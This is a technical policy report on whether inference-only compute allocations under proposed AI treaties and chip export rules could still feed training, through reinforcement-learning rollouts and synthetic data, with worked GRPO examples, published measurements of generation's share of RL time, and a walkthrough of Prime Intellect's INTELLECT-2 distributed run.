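# Reinforcement-learning samples and synthetic data as training done on inference-only hardware

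## What an inference-only allocation allows, and the assumption behind it

An inference-only allocation is a supply of computing power that the recipient may use to run AI models but not to train them. Inference means running a finished model, and it covers nearly everything the public encounters as AI, from a chatbot's reply to a program that drafts a contract. Training is the separate, earlier process that produces the model. Several recent proposals for international agreements on AI rely on this distinction, because a country that accepted the restriction could keep using existing AI in its hospitals and firms while nobody built a more powerful system.

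An inference-only allocation can still contribute to training, because much of the work in training now consists of running models. A developer may have a model attempt thousands of problems and then train it on the successful attempts, or have one model write text to train another. A recipient could do that part on the supervised hardware, take the resulting text out, and do the training on a small cluster that the provider of the allocation does not monitor (an outside cluster). How much the recipient would gain is a quantitative question that requires defining some terms.

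### Training and inference

A language model consists of a list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The weights determine what the model does, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. One is picked and added to the text, and the computation repeats.

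The smallest example is a model with a single weight, w. It takes one question, "7 × 8 =", and can give two replies, "56" or "54". It replies "56" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). When w is 0, that probability is 50%, so the model is guessing.

A round of training starts with the forward pass, in which the model computes its prediction for an example whose right answer the trainer knows. Here it gives "56" a probability p of 0.5. The trainer turns this into a penalty called the loss. In this case the loss is −ln p, or 0.69, and it would fall to zero if the model became certain of the right answer. The backward pass then computes, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. The resulting list of slopes is the gradient. Here it has one entry, −(1 − p) = −0.5, so raising w lowers the loss. The update moves each weight a short step in the direction that reduces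 the loss. With a step size of 1, w goes from 0 to 0.5, and the probability of "56" rises to 62%.

Inference runs only the forward pass. If the updated model is asked the question a thousand times, it answers "56" about 620 times, and w stays at 0.5. Somala draws the same contrast in *Ban the H20*, describing inference as forward passes without backpropagation (another name for the backward pass) or updates.

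Engineers count arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one an addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, a model that uses all its weights for every token performs about two FLOP per weight per token in the forward pass and about four more in the backward pass. A model with 100 billion weights therefore needs about 200 billion FLOP per token for inference and 600 billion per token for training. The same accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, can do both.

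Training and inference differ more in how much data must move between accelerators. A large training run divides its examples among thousands of accelerators, which must pool their gradients at each update before any of them can continue. A gradient has one entry per weight, so for a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per entry, it takes up 200 gigabytes. Inference needs only a group of accelerators big enough to hold the weights, and the group sends out only text, which comes to a few kilobytes for a thousand-token answer.

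Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Post-training then adjusts the model so that it follows instructions, works through hard problems and uses tools. Both stages involve running models, though this is more visible in post-training.

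### Training that consists of running models

In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the trainer supplies a way of scoring them. Each complete attempt at an answer is called a rollout. If the toy model at w = 0.5 answers eight times, five rollouts might give "56" and three "54". A grader, here a program that multiplies, scores each "56" as 1 and each "54" as 0. The trainer then makes the correct rollouts more likely. Each one pushes w up by 1 − p, or 0.38, and the wrong ones contribute nothing, so the average push across the eight is 0.24. This raises the weight to 0.74 and the probability of "56" to 68%.

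That round took eight runs of the model, eight gradings and one update. Only the update changed a weight, and it can happen on different machines from those that produced the rollouts. A trainer elsewhere needs the eight answers and their scores. In a real system, each rollout may run to thousands of tokens as a model works towards a proof or repairs a program, but the work can be divided in the same way. But to keep training on-policy, meaning that rollouts come from the current version of the model or a very recent one, the next eight rollouts should come from a model with w at 0.74, so somebody has to send the new weight to the machines that generate them.

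Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose the teacher is a copy of the toy model with w = 3, which answers "56" 95% of the time, and a hundred samples from it contain 95 answers of "56" and 5 of "54". A student that starts at w = 0 can train on those hundred lines just as it would on lines written by people. Repeated updates bring its weight to about 2.9, where its probabilities match the proportions in the hundred lines, even though the student's owner has never seen the teacher's weight.

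The hundred lines are synthetic data, which is training data that a model wrote. Distillation is one use for such data. A developer can also have a model write practice problems with worked solutions, or rewrite web pages as textbook passages, and then train a successor on the result. In every case the text comes from ordinary inference, so the teacher's machines did the same kind of work for these hundred lines as they do for customers.

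### Proposals to hold hardware to inference

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan aims to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability across intellectual work) until 2040. The United States and China would begin with a temporary pause. Countries would declare their computing infrastructure and stop new training runs, while existing models kept running. After long negotiations, training would resume under rules requiring frontier companies to share their algorithms with one another. Kokotajlo wants the benefits of AI to continue, and told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers". Under Plan A, data centres would multiply while the deal lasts, so inspectors would have more hardware to watch.

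The pause therefore depends on evidence that data centres in use are running inference, and nobody has a finished method for producing that evidence. In their notes to an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox urge engineers to build "inference-only retrofit kits", which would restrict existing accelerators to inference, along with other checking devices. In *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Buteau doubts that the matter is settled, because proving "continuously and across jurisdictions" that a data centre runs only permitted inference is a different problem from tracking chips. He adds that the plan loses much of its force if better algorithms allow small clusters to train dangerous systems, a condition that matters a great deal for an outside cluster.

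The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence built with present methods as likely to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while leaving people the AI they already use. The draft limits how many FLOP a training run can use. It also requires owners to move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities, where inspectors would first determine whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access, though tamper-resistant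 mechanisms on the chips might later take over some of the work. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a facility must shut down if inspectors cannot confirm what its chips are doing.

Scher and colleagues focus on training because they think no model too dangerous to run exists yet, and that it is easiest to act before somebody trains one. Once such a model existed, governments would have to control inference as well, and those controls "would require more invasive measures". They acknowledge that progress in inference could undermine their plan. Models such as OpenAI's o-series get better answers by computing longer over each question, so inference has begun to provide improvements that once required a bigger training run. They warn that a future method that made much better use of inference or fine-tuning (a light form of post-training) would be a major risk to the agreement and might appear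 with little warning. They propose restricting research into such methods as part of their response.

The concern about o-series models differs from the concern about data. Running a model for longer improves its answers without changing its weights, so the improvement lasts only while the extra computing continues. But if the recipient saves those answers and trains on them elsewhere, the improvement remains after the allocation ends.

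### The argument over Nvidia's H20

US policymakers have already fought over a looser version of this idea, in which the chip's design set the limit and no inspector enforced it. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to fit under American export limits. According to Fortune (2025), it trains models more slowly than the H100 but runs them faster. It runs them faster because of its memory. To produce each token, an accelerator has to reread the model's weights and a stored record of the conversation so far, and Somala explains that the speed of this reading often limits inference before the speed of arithmetic does. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.4 terabytes a second for the H100. At its peak, it produces about 20% more tokens per second than the H100.

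In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, and Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion charge. In July the administration changed course. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" (Lowe 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*) and argued that American firms should take market share from Huawei.

Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* gives a more careful defence, reconstructing the argument for selling without fully endorsing it. He writes that American controls since 2022 had targeted China's ability to build frontier models and left its wider economy alone. On this argument, a ban on an inference chip would hit the use of AI in every Chinese business, and Beijing might respond by upsetting a competition that was going well for the United States. The argument works only if inference and development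 are separable, and Leicht says they more or less are, calling the H20 "a chip for deployment, not development". He concedes that the line blurs, since the chip helps to improve pre-trained models. His firmest claim is that a country with only H20s could not build a competitive frontier model. That may well be right, but Chinese firms own other accelerators too.

Critics attacked the separation of inference from training. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on April 11 that the H20's inference capacity was critical for reinforcement learning and "synthetic data generation". Four days later, the Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* made the same point about a pending order of more than 1.3 million chips worth over $16 billion. It argued that inference had once seemed secondary but had become central to training,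 while the export rules still reflected the earlier period. After the July reversal, ARI (2025) published a second letter, in which 20 experts and former officials called inference "the process responsible for the dramatic capabilities gains" of the newest reasoning models. According to The Decoder's *Former officials say Nvidia's H20 chip will aid China's military AI*, Nvidia dismissed that letter as "misguided" and said the chip would not enhance anyone's military capabilities.

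Critics made several arguments, only some of which concern data. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), wrote to Lutnick that Tencent had reportedly trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. If so, owners can use the chip for ordinary training, and the problem is that nobody inspects how they use it. (The Institute for Progress says more cautiously that company reports suggest this may have happened.) The Senate Banking Committee published a letter stressing that reasoning models improve while they run, the same effect that worries MIRI. Leicht raises the further possibility that using H20s to answer users frees smuggled training accelerators for training. This would happen under an inference-only allocation even if every token went to a paying customer.

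The letters offer little support for their remaining claim, about reinforcement learning and synthetic data. They correctly state that inference feeds training, but they do not estimate how much a given number of H20s would improve a model. Moolenaar writes that H20s "directly enabled" R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but he relies on his own committee's earlier report, and his letter does not separate generating rollouts from the rest of the work.

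The debate moved on before this was settled. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power and is better at training than any other chip available in China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Sales of such a chip could no longer be defended on the grounds that it was for inference. Sacks soon said that China was turning the H200 down anyway, according to Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

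### The three premises

The treaty drafts and the better defence of the H20 lean on the same reasoning. Set out as premises, the case for an inference-only allocation is this:

1. Large-scale training needs many accelerators with fast connections between them.
2. An inspector can hold hardware to inference.
3. Users consume what inference produces, and it adds nothing to the recipient's ability to build models.

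The way companies build supports the premise that frontier training needs much larger sites than inference. Anthropic expects frontier training in 2028 to require data centres of five gigawatts, while inference can run on a broad network of sites. Somala describes the same asymmetry in China, where many reported clusters of 10,000 accelerators were actually disconnected groups, poorly suited to pre-training a frontier model but suitable for serving one. The premise may not hold in future. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large run, and that a government breaking a treaty would have a strong incentive to try.

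Scher and Thiergart are hopeful that an inspector could enforce the condition by limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips would have fast links to one another, but their connection to everything else would have only enough bandwidth for the tokens of a conversation, too little for gradients. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology. They are less hopeful about recognising training from outside signs such as power consumption when a well-funded state is trying to disguise it, and most of the methods they survey need years of research. However, rollouts and synthetic data are text, so they could pass through the slow connection, and an inspector could enforce the limit perfectly without knowing what the text was for.

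Much therefore depends on the third premise, which its defenders seldom state. It is implicit in Leicht's "deployment, not development", and in any scheme that sorts chips into those that run old models and those that train new ones. The premise is that inference is used up when it is run, like electricity for lighting. This is true of much inference. Most customer-service replies, for example, are never used for training. The premise also need not hold perfectly for an allocation to make sense. A provider can tolerate some leakage as long as the allocation would not let the recipient train a much better model than it could on its outside cluster alone. The rest of this report examines the third premise, and the second where the third depends on it, as it does when a recipient would have to keep loading new weights onto supervised machines.

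## How much of reinforcement learning is generation

The premise that inference adds nothing to its recipient's models is weakest in reinforcement learning. An inference-only allocation could take over the work of generating rollouts, so the relief it gives an outside cluster depends on that work's share of the total. Estimates of the share range from a quarter to more than nine tenths, and much of the difference comes from the choice of unit.

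### One step, worked by hand

A step is one round of generating, grading and updating. The toy model's trainer used the grader's scores directly. In practice, trainers first turn the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than a baseline, as Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. When no program can judge the answers, a second model often grades them, which adds inference.

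DeepSeek trained R1 with a method of this kind called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is now in common use. It compares each rollout only with the others written for the same problem. If a rollout scores r, and the scores in its group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its advantage is

A = (r − μ) / σ

with a tiny constant added to σ so that the trainer never divides by zero. The trainer then adjusts the weights to increase

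J = average of min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·KL

where the average runs over every token of every rollout. The ratio ρ is the probability that the model now gives to a token, divided by the probability it had when the model wrote the rollout. It starts at 1 and drifts as the weights change. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε (ε is often 0.2), so the trainer gains nothing by moving very far on the evidence of one batch. KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets how heavily that drift counts. Some trainers set β to zero, and the example here does too.

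The toy model with one weight ended its last round at w = 0.74, where it answers "56" to "7 × 8 =" 68% of the time. Suppose it now writes a group of four rollouts, three with the answer "56" and one with "54". The scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of +0.58, and the wrong one has −1.73. Since ρ is still 1, each rollout contributes its advantage times the slope of its log-probability, which is 0.32 for "56" and −0.68 for "54". A right answer contributes 0.19. The wrong one contributes 1.17, because a negative advantage times a negative slope is positive. The average over the four is 0.43, so with a step size of 1 the weight rises to 1.17 and the probability of "56" to 76%.

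The wrong answer accounted for two thirds of that update, so failures are useful in GRPO training as well as successes. A second update on the same four rollouts achieves less. The ratio ρ for "54" has fallen to 0.73, below the floor of 0.8, so clipping removes that rollout's contribution and leaves only the three weak ones. To make much more progress, the trainer needs new rollouts from the updated weights.

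Training also needs groups of answers with mixed results. If all four answers in a group are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training, though it took as much computation to generate as any other. Gholipour and colleagues call such a group degenerate. At a success rate of 68%, about 22% of groups of four are degenerate, and at 95%, 81% are. With groups of sixteen, only 44% are degenerate at a 95% success rate, but each group takes four times as much generation. As a model improves on a fixed set of problems, a smaller share of its rollouts is therefore useful for training.

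### The same step in FLOP and in accelerator time

By a rule of thumb, generation accounts for a minority of the arithmetic in reinforcement learning. Let N be the number of active weights, those used to process a given token, which in many recent models are only a fraction of the total. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it about 6N. If the trainer uses every token once, generation is 2N out of 8N, or 25%. The share rises if the trainer discards rollouts, reaching half when it uses only a third of the tokens and three quarters when it uses one in nine. Many systems also run the finished text through the model again to recompute each token's probability before training. If every token is used once, this extra 2N lowers generation's share to 20%.

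Generation's share is far larger when measured in accelerator time, because the accelerators spend most of that time waiting for data from memory. Take a model with 100 billion weights, which fill 200 gigabytes, on four H100s with a total of 320 gigabytes of memory. The four can read 13.6 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes about 15 milliseconds. Each pass yields one token, so a single rollout can generate at most 68 tokens a second. That takes 13.6 trillion FLOP a second, about a third of one percent of the nearly 4,000 trillion the hardware can perform.

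Operators improve on this by generating several rollouts at once, so that each pass through the weights produces a token for all of them. Long reasoning limits how many rollouts they can run together, because each needs its own stored record of the text so far. Qin, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Seer* that this record can grow from a few hundred megabytes to tens of gigabytes. Twelve rollouts at 10 gigabytes each fill the remaining memory of the four H100s. Every pass must then read all 320 gigabytes, and the group produces about 510 tokens a second, which is still less than 3% of its peak arithmetic. In training, the text already exists, so the accelerators can process thousands of tokens in one pass, and arithmetic speed matters much more.

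The same gap appears within inference, because reading a prompt also means processing existing text. In *PEARL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) recorded a model with 30 billion weights as it repaired software, reading files and test results between short replies. In one interval, reading accounted for 96.7% of the tokens and 26.5% of the time, while writing the other 3.3% of the tokens took the remaining 73.5% of the time. Writing a token thus took about 80 times as long as reading one, for roughly the same number of FLOP.

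To convert FLOP to accelerator time, suppose accelerators reach 3% of their peak arithmetic when generating and 25% when training. The training figure is within the 15–35% that *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, the body of the article gives 5–20% and its appendix 1–10%, which shows how imprecise estimates from outside the companies are. Generation then takes 2/0.03, or 67 units of time, and training takes 6/0.25, or 24. So a step that is 25% generation in FLOP is 74% generation in accelerator time.

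A recipient's apparent gain under an agreement depends on the unit used to measure it. If the recipient moved generation onto the allocation, the outside cluster would use only a quarter less FLOP but finish its run in about a quarter of the time. This would weaken the limit on unmonitored chips in MIRI's draft treaty much more than its limit on FLOP.

### What trainers have measured

Most published measurements give generation's share of the time in each step when the same accelerators alternate between generating and training, so this is also its share of accelerator-hours. Qin and colleagues, at the Chinese company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, timed three of Moonshot's production workloads. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *History Rhymes*, timed GRPO training of models with 32 billion weights, with several maximum answer lengths. Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating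 RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, broke down the seconds in each step for an 8-billion-weight model on 32 Nvidia accelerators. Among the smaller-scale measurements, *SRT* (2026) averaged over four training algorithms, and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) used four older accelerators.

| Model | Task and setup | Time spent generating | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
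| Kimi K2, about a trillion weights | Moonshot production workload | 87% | Qin and colleagues |
| Moonlight | Moonshot production workload | 84% | Qin and colleagues |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, 72 billion weights | Moonshot production workload | 63% | Qin and colleagues |
| 32 billion weights | Mathematics, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 91% | He and colleagues |
| 32 billion weights | Programming, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 84% | He and colleagues |
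| 32 billion weights | Answers up to 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% | He and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics, model already trained to reason | 72% | Iso and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics, straight from pre-training | 66% | Iso and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Average of four algorithms | 65% | *SRT* |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO on four A40 accelerators | at least 50% | *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* |

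Most of these teams were building systems to speed up generation, so they had reason to pick workloads where it was slow, but their figures still agree fairly well with the rough conversion from FLOP. In the 8-billion-weight run that began from a reasoning model, generation took 134 of the 185 seconds in each step. If an allocation had supplied the rollouts as fast as the trainer could use them, the same 32 accelerators would have needed 52 seconds a step and could have made 3.6 times as many updates. The factor is nearly eight with the Kimi K2 figures.

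When separate machines generate and train at the same time, generation's share of the running time can overstate or understate its share of the hardware use. Zhu and colleagues gave generation four times as many accelerators as training, and it still took 81.8% of the running time in their test with Qwen3-8B. Generation therefore used about 95% of the accelerator-hours, excluding idle time. Iso and colleagues also used 12 machines to generate and 4 to train in one arrangement. The trainer waited for rollouts for only 10 seconds of each 75-second step, so generation seems to add little time, although it occupied three quarters of the machines. Gage (2025), in *Maximizing generation efficiency during RL training*, a post for a venture capital firm, claims that at many top laboratories as much as 90% of the accelerators in a run generate data. He gives no source, but the figure is consistent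 with the published ones.

Setups that generate rollouts and train on separate machines matter most for an inference-only allocation, because they show that the two jobs need not share hardware. Prime Intellect went further with INTELLECT-2 and generated the rollouts on machines scattered across the internet.

### What pushes the share up

Answer length has the clearest effect on how much of training time goes to generation. Answers get longer as a model learns to reason, and He and colleagues saw the average grow from about 1,000 tokens to 10,000 over 320 steps. Each added token needs another pass through memory, and the growing record of the text leaves room for fewer rollouts at once. When Gholipour and colleagues timed training on shorter answers, like those a deployed product gives, generation took only 49% of each step. That share rose to 58% when they lengthened the reasoning.

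Long answers also leave accelerators idle. Within a batch, one rollout may take a few hundred tokens and another 96,000, and in the simplest arrangement the update cannot begin until every rollout has finished. He and colleagues found that the accelerator that finished first sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. *TIDE* (2026) estimates that idle and poorly used accelerators waste 17–40% of accelerator-hours in each step, across two datasets and two kinds of hardware. Part of what the table counts as generation is therefore waiting, and better scheduling can remove some of it. An operator could also fill the idle time with other work, and a recipient that serves ordinary customers from the same allocation would have plenty.

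Researchers sample many rollouts for each problem, typically 8 to 16 with GRPO according to Qin and colleagues, though some have used 512 or more. Each extra rollout adds inference, but sampling more of them does little on its own to change generation's share, because the trainer has to process them too.

Generation's share rises when the trainer discards some rollouts, most obviously those in degenerate groups. It may also drop rollouts that came from weights too many updates old. Gholipour and colleagues list methods that try to predict which problems will produce uninformative groups and skip them beforehand. GRESO needed 3.35 times fewer rollouts without losing quality, and MoPPS saved 75–79%. These savings roughly indicate how much generation ordinary training wastes. A recipient with a generous allocation and a small trainer might well choose the wasteful method, generating freely and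 sending out only the informative groups.

Agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many turns, add a different sort of delay because the model waits for a program to carry out each command. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) describes tool calls that stall for seconds, so an accelerator running one rollout at a time would sit idle during each stall. Setting up the simulated computer in which the agent works can take even longer. *RollArt* (2025) reports that when these environments hit timeouts, set-up alone took 78% of rollout time.

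Overlapping many rollouts recovers some of the loss. *Part II* (2025), a report on the ROLL Flash training system, describes how this cut a software-engineering run from 10.2 hours to 8.3. But no accelerator produces tokens for an agent while it waits for a test suite, and Patel and AJ (2025) note in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that most environments run on servers with ordinary processors. High generation shares for agent tasks therefore overstate how much inference those tasks require. A recipient would also need a good deal of ordinary computing power alongside the allocation, or at least a connection from the supervised machines to servers elsewhere.

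### How many rollouts are worth generating

A recipient with plenty of inference could spend it on more problems, on more attempts at each problem or on more updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 hours of time on Nvidia H200 accelerators to find the best division. They define the budget as

C = B × n × M

where B is the number of problems in a step, n the number of rollouts per problem and M the number of updates. Their main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, on mathematics problems that they had sorted by difficulty. The model solved the easy ones in 30–60% of attempts before training and the hard ones in about 6% at most.

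With 32 easy problems in each step, runs with few rollouts per problem improved quickly and then levelled off. Runs with more rollouts started slowly but later overtook them. The best number of rollouts per problem therefore rose with the budget until it reached 512, and runs with as many as 2,048 did no better.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the benefit to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem undoes progress on another. Larger groups spread the progress more evenly. On the hard problems, the best n levelled off sooner, and 512 gave a worse final model than smaller values did. When a model almost never solves a problem, most extra attempts fail and carry little signal, so the budget is better used for more updates on problems the model has begun to solve. Having fewer problems also lowers the limit on the best n, which stopped rising at 256 with 500 easy problems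 instead of 6,000.

The pattern held for two other models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, and under two other training algorithms, though the best n varied. The figure of 512 can't be assumed to hold for a frontier model, because the models tested were small, their answers in the main experiments were capped at 8,192 tokens, and the budget counts rollouts rather than FLOP (though counting tokens gave nearly the same curve). Changing n also moved the final score by only about 3% on hard problems, compared with 9% on easy ones.

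Generating more rollouts per problem allows fewer weight refreshes for the same total number of rollouts, which makes it easier to run inference-only machines at a distance from the outside training cluster. With 32 problems and 8 rollouts each, the generating machines need new weights after every 256 rollouts, but with 512 rollouts each, they can produce 16,384 first. The gain is limited because the training cluster still has to train on the rollouts it keeps. At 6N FLOP per token, 64 times as many rollouts per problem requires 64 times as much training compute, unless the cluster discards most of them.

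### Where generation does not dominate

All these figures are shares of reinforcement learning, which is only one part of building a model. Pre-training needs no rollouts at all. Patel and AJ wrote in June 2025 that the money laboratories were spending on reinforcement learning was generally small, especially next to pre-training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) likewise describes it as a small fraction of total training cost when OpenAI built o1 and o3, its early reasoning models. If reinforcement learning took a tenth of a model's accelerator time and generation took 80% of that, generation would account for 8% of the whole. Companies have probably raised the proportion since, but neither source offers a current figure. (How much capability each further unit of reinforcement learning buys is in dispute as well.)

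Engineers are also making generation faster. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts a few tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one pass. This reads the weights once for several tokens and leaves the statistics of the output unchanged. Iso and colleagues used it to cut generation to 63% of each step's time in the run that began from a reasoning model, and to 53% in the run that began straight from pre-training. *SPEC-RL* (2025) reused text from earlier rollouts as the draft and cut generation for an 8-billion-weight model from 768 seconds a step to 306. Longer answers have so far had the opposite effect, and it is hard to say which effect will be larger.

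All of a released model's training, taken together, accounts for a minority of its developer's spending on research computing. Denain and Wu compared three companies in a March 2026 report for the research institute Epoch AI. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch estimate for 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, had disclosed their research computing spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used in each released model's final run, including pre-training and post-training, and converted it into dollars using assumed rental prices and utilisation. They matched each period's spending to models released about three months later, because developers pay for the work months before launch.

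Final runs accounted for 9.6% of research computing spending at OpenAI (about $5 billion in total), 22.6% at MiniMax (about $141 million) and 12.3% at Z.ai (about $216 million). The MiniMax share depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and it falls to about 12% without that family of models. Denain and Wu caution that research work uses accelerators less efficiently than a final run does, so its share of FLOP would be lower than its share of spending.

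The rest of the money went on experiments, unreleased models and generating synthetic data. Denain and Wu do not say how it was divided among them, so a provider cannot use their figures to work out how much of a developer's research could run on an inference-only allocation. All of the synthetic data could be generated on such an allocation, but trial runs of pre-training could not be done there. Reinforcement-learning experiments could run partly on it, since each one repeats the same loop at a smaller scale. The measurements on 1.5-billion-weight models suggest that generation takes at least half of the accelerator time even at that scale.

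## Reinforcement learning split between distant sites

Generation can take most of the accelerator time in reinforcement learning, but a recipient can move it onto an inference-only allocation only if the machines that generate rollouts can work far from the machines that train on them. Several companies now train this way. This works because the generating machines send the trainer text and scores, and the trainer sends them new weights. The generating machines exchange no gradients and do not need to communicate with one another, since each rollout is a separate attempt at a problem.

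The generating machines receive far more data than they send. In each round of the INTELLECT-2 run, they wrote 4,096 answers. If each answer were 10,000 tokens long, at about four bytes of text per token, the batch would be roughly 160 megabytes. The weights sent to the machines were 62 gigabytes, nearly 400 times as much.

Sending new weights to the generating machines takes time. In a synchronous system, these machines stop until the new version arrives, so a slow connection delays the whole run. In an asynchronous system, they keep generating with the old weights, and the trainer accepts rollouts from a version or two back. According to *Train High, Ship Low* (2026), systems that span the internet are asynchronous and limit how far behind the rollouts may fall. Some methods tolerate very little delay, including a form of distillation in which the student model writes the text itself.

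### How INTELLECT-2 worked

Prime Intellect, a company that builds software for training on scattered hardware, released INTELLECT-2 in May 2025. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe two weeks of reinforcement learning on a model with 32 billion weights, starting from QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model that its developers had already trained heavily with reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect ran the training on a central cluster, and anyone could contribute machines to generate rollouts. According to the company's launch announcement, also titled *INTELLECT-2*, a computer with four RTX 3090s (graphics cards sold to gamers) could take part.

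The training software, PRIME-RL, runs training and inference as two separate programs that share no memory and exchange only files. Rollouts go to the trainer as data files, and weights come back as checkpoints (saved copies of the model). Each generating machine looks up which round still lacks rollouts and works on that one, so contributors could join or leave during the run.

A round began with 256 problems in mathematics or programming, and the contributors' machines wrote 16 answers to each. The same machines graded the answers by comparing them with a known solution or by running the model's code against tests. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0, with a deduction if the answer's length missed a target in the prompt. The trainer discarded any group in which all 16 answers had the same score, and requested more until it had a full batch. It then updated the model eight times, using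 512 answers each time.

A program called SHARDCAST distributed the new weights. It cut the checkpoint into pieces and passed them through a network of relay servers, much as a video service keeps copies of a film near its viewers. Contributors could start downloading before the relays had the whole file. The average delivery took 14 minutes, a rate of about 590 megabits a second.

In the main run, contributors then needed about 29 minutes to supply a full batch of checked rollouts. The time from the start of a delivery to a usable batch was roughly 43 minutes, while the trainer needed only 21 minutes for each round. The team therefore accepted rollouts from weights two rounds old, which kept the training accelerators almost continuously busy.

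### Checking the work of strangers

Since anyone could join, a contributor might have run a smaller model and submitted its answers as if they came from the required one. Prime Intellect guarded against this with a method called TOPLOC. While a contributor's machine generates an answer, it records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens. A trusted machine later runs the finished answer through the correct model and checks whether the fingerprints match.

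Because the trusted machine only reads the answer, Jaghouar and colleagues could check it up to 100 times faster than a contributor could produce it. They saved more time by checking only a random sample. Making the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%. The method also detected contributors who ran the right model at reduced numerical precision.

Other checks dealt with simpler ways of cheating. A formula based on each contributor's address and the round number assigned the problems, so contributors could not pick easy ones. They also could not save effort by cutting answers short, because the model had to have given the end of the answer a probability above 10%. If a file failed a check, the trainer never used it, and the system expelled the contributor who sent it.

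A recipient that generated rollouts on its own allocation would trust the machines and could leave all of this out. Its system could be simpler than INTELLECT-2, and probably faster, because its generating machines would be together and well connected instead of in strangers' homes and offices.

### How much computing the contributors supplied

Jaghouar and colleagues estimate that inference used about 4.5 times as many FLOP as training, or 82% of the total. The rule of thumb gives 25% when a trainer uses every token once. Part of the difference comes from the discarded groups, which required inference but no training. But discarding alone would explain the 4.5 ratio only if the trainer threw away more than nine tokens in every ten. The team may instead have counted what the accelerators could have computed in the time, in which case 82% is close to the shares of accelerator time measured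 in other training runs. On either reading, the contributors supplied at least four fifths of the computing capacity.

They expect the proportion to rise. As models move on to harder problems, fewer attempts succeed, so a trainer needs more attempts to find the informative ones. Prime Intellect sees this as an advantage because contributors can do more of the work in a run that relies more on inference. It would also make an inference-only allocation more useful to a recipient with a small outside cluster.

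### The test of delayed weights

Before the main run, the team tested whether generating rollouts with old weights would harm training. They repeated DeepScaleR, an earlier project that had trained a model with 1.5 billion weights synchronously. In their asynchronous versions, the rollouts came from weights up to four updates old, and rewards rose along the same curve as in the synchronous run.

This is reassuring for small models, but large ones may behave differently. The test model had about a twentieth of INTELLECT-2's weights and worked within 2,048 tokens. In other trials, Jaghouar and colleagues found that some instability appeared only in larger models. Small models trained smoothly, but the gradients of two 32-billion-weight models kept growing, a pattern that often came before a collapse. They do not attribute this growth to the delay, and they controlled it well enough to finish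 the run by limiting the size of each update more tightly. They also say that delays of more than two rounds need further study.

### How much the model improved

INTELLECT-2 was only slightly better than the model it started from, according to the team's own tests.

| Test | QwQ-32B (start) | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
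| LiveCodeBench, programming | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
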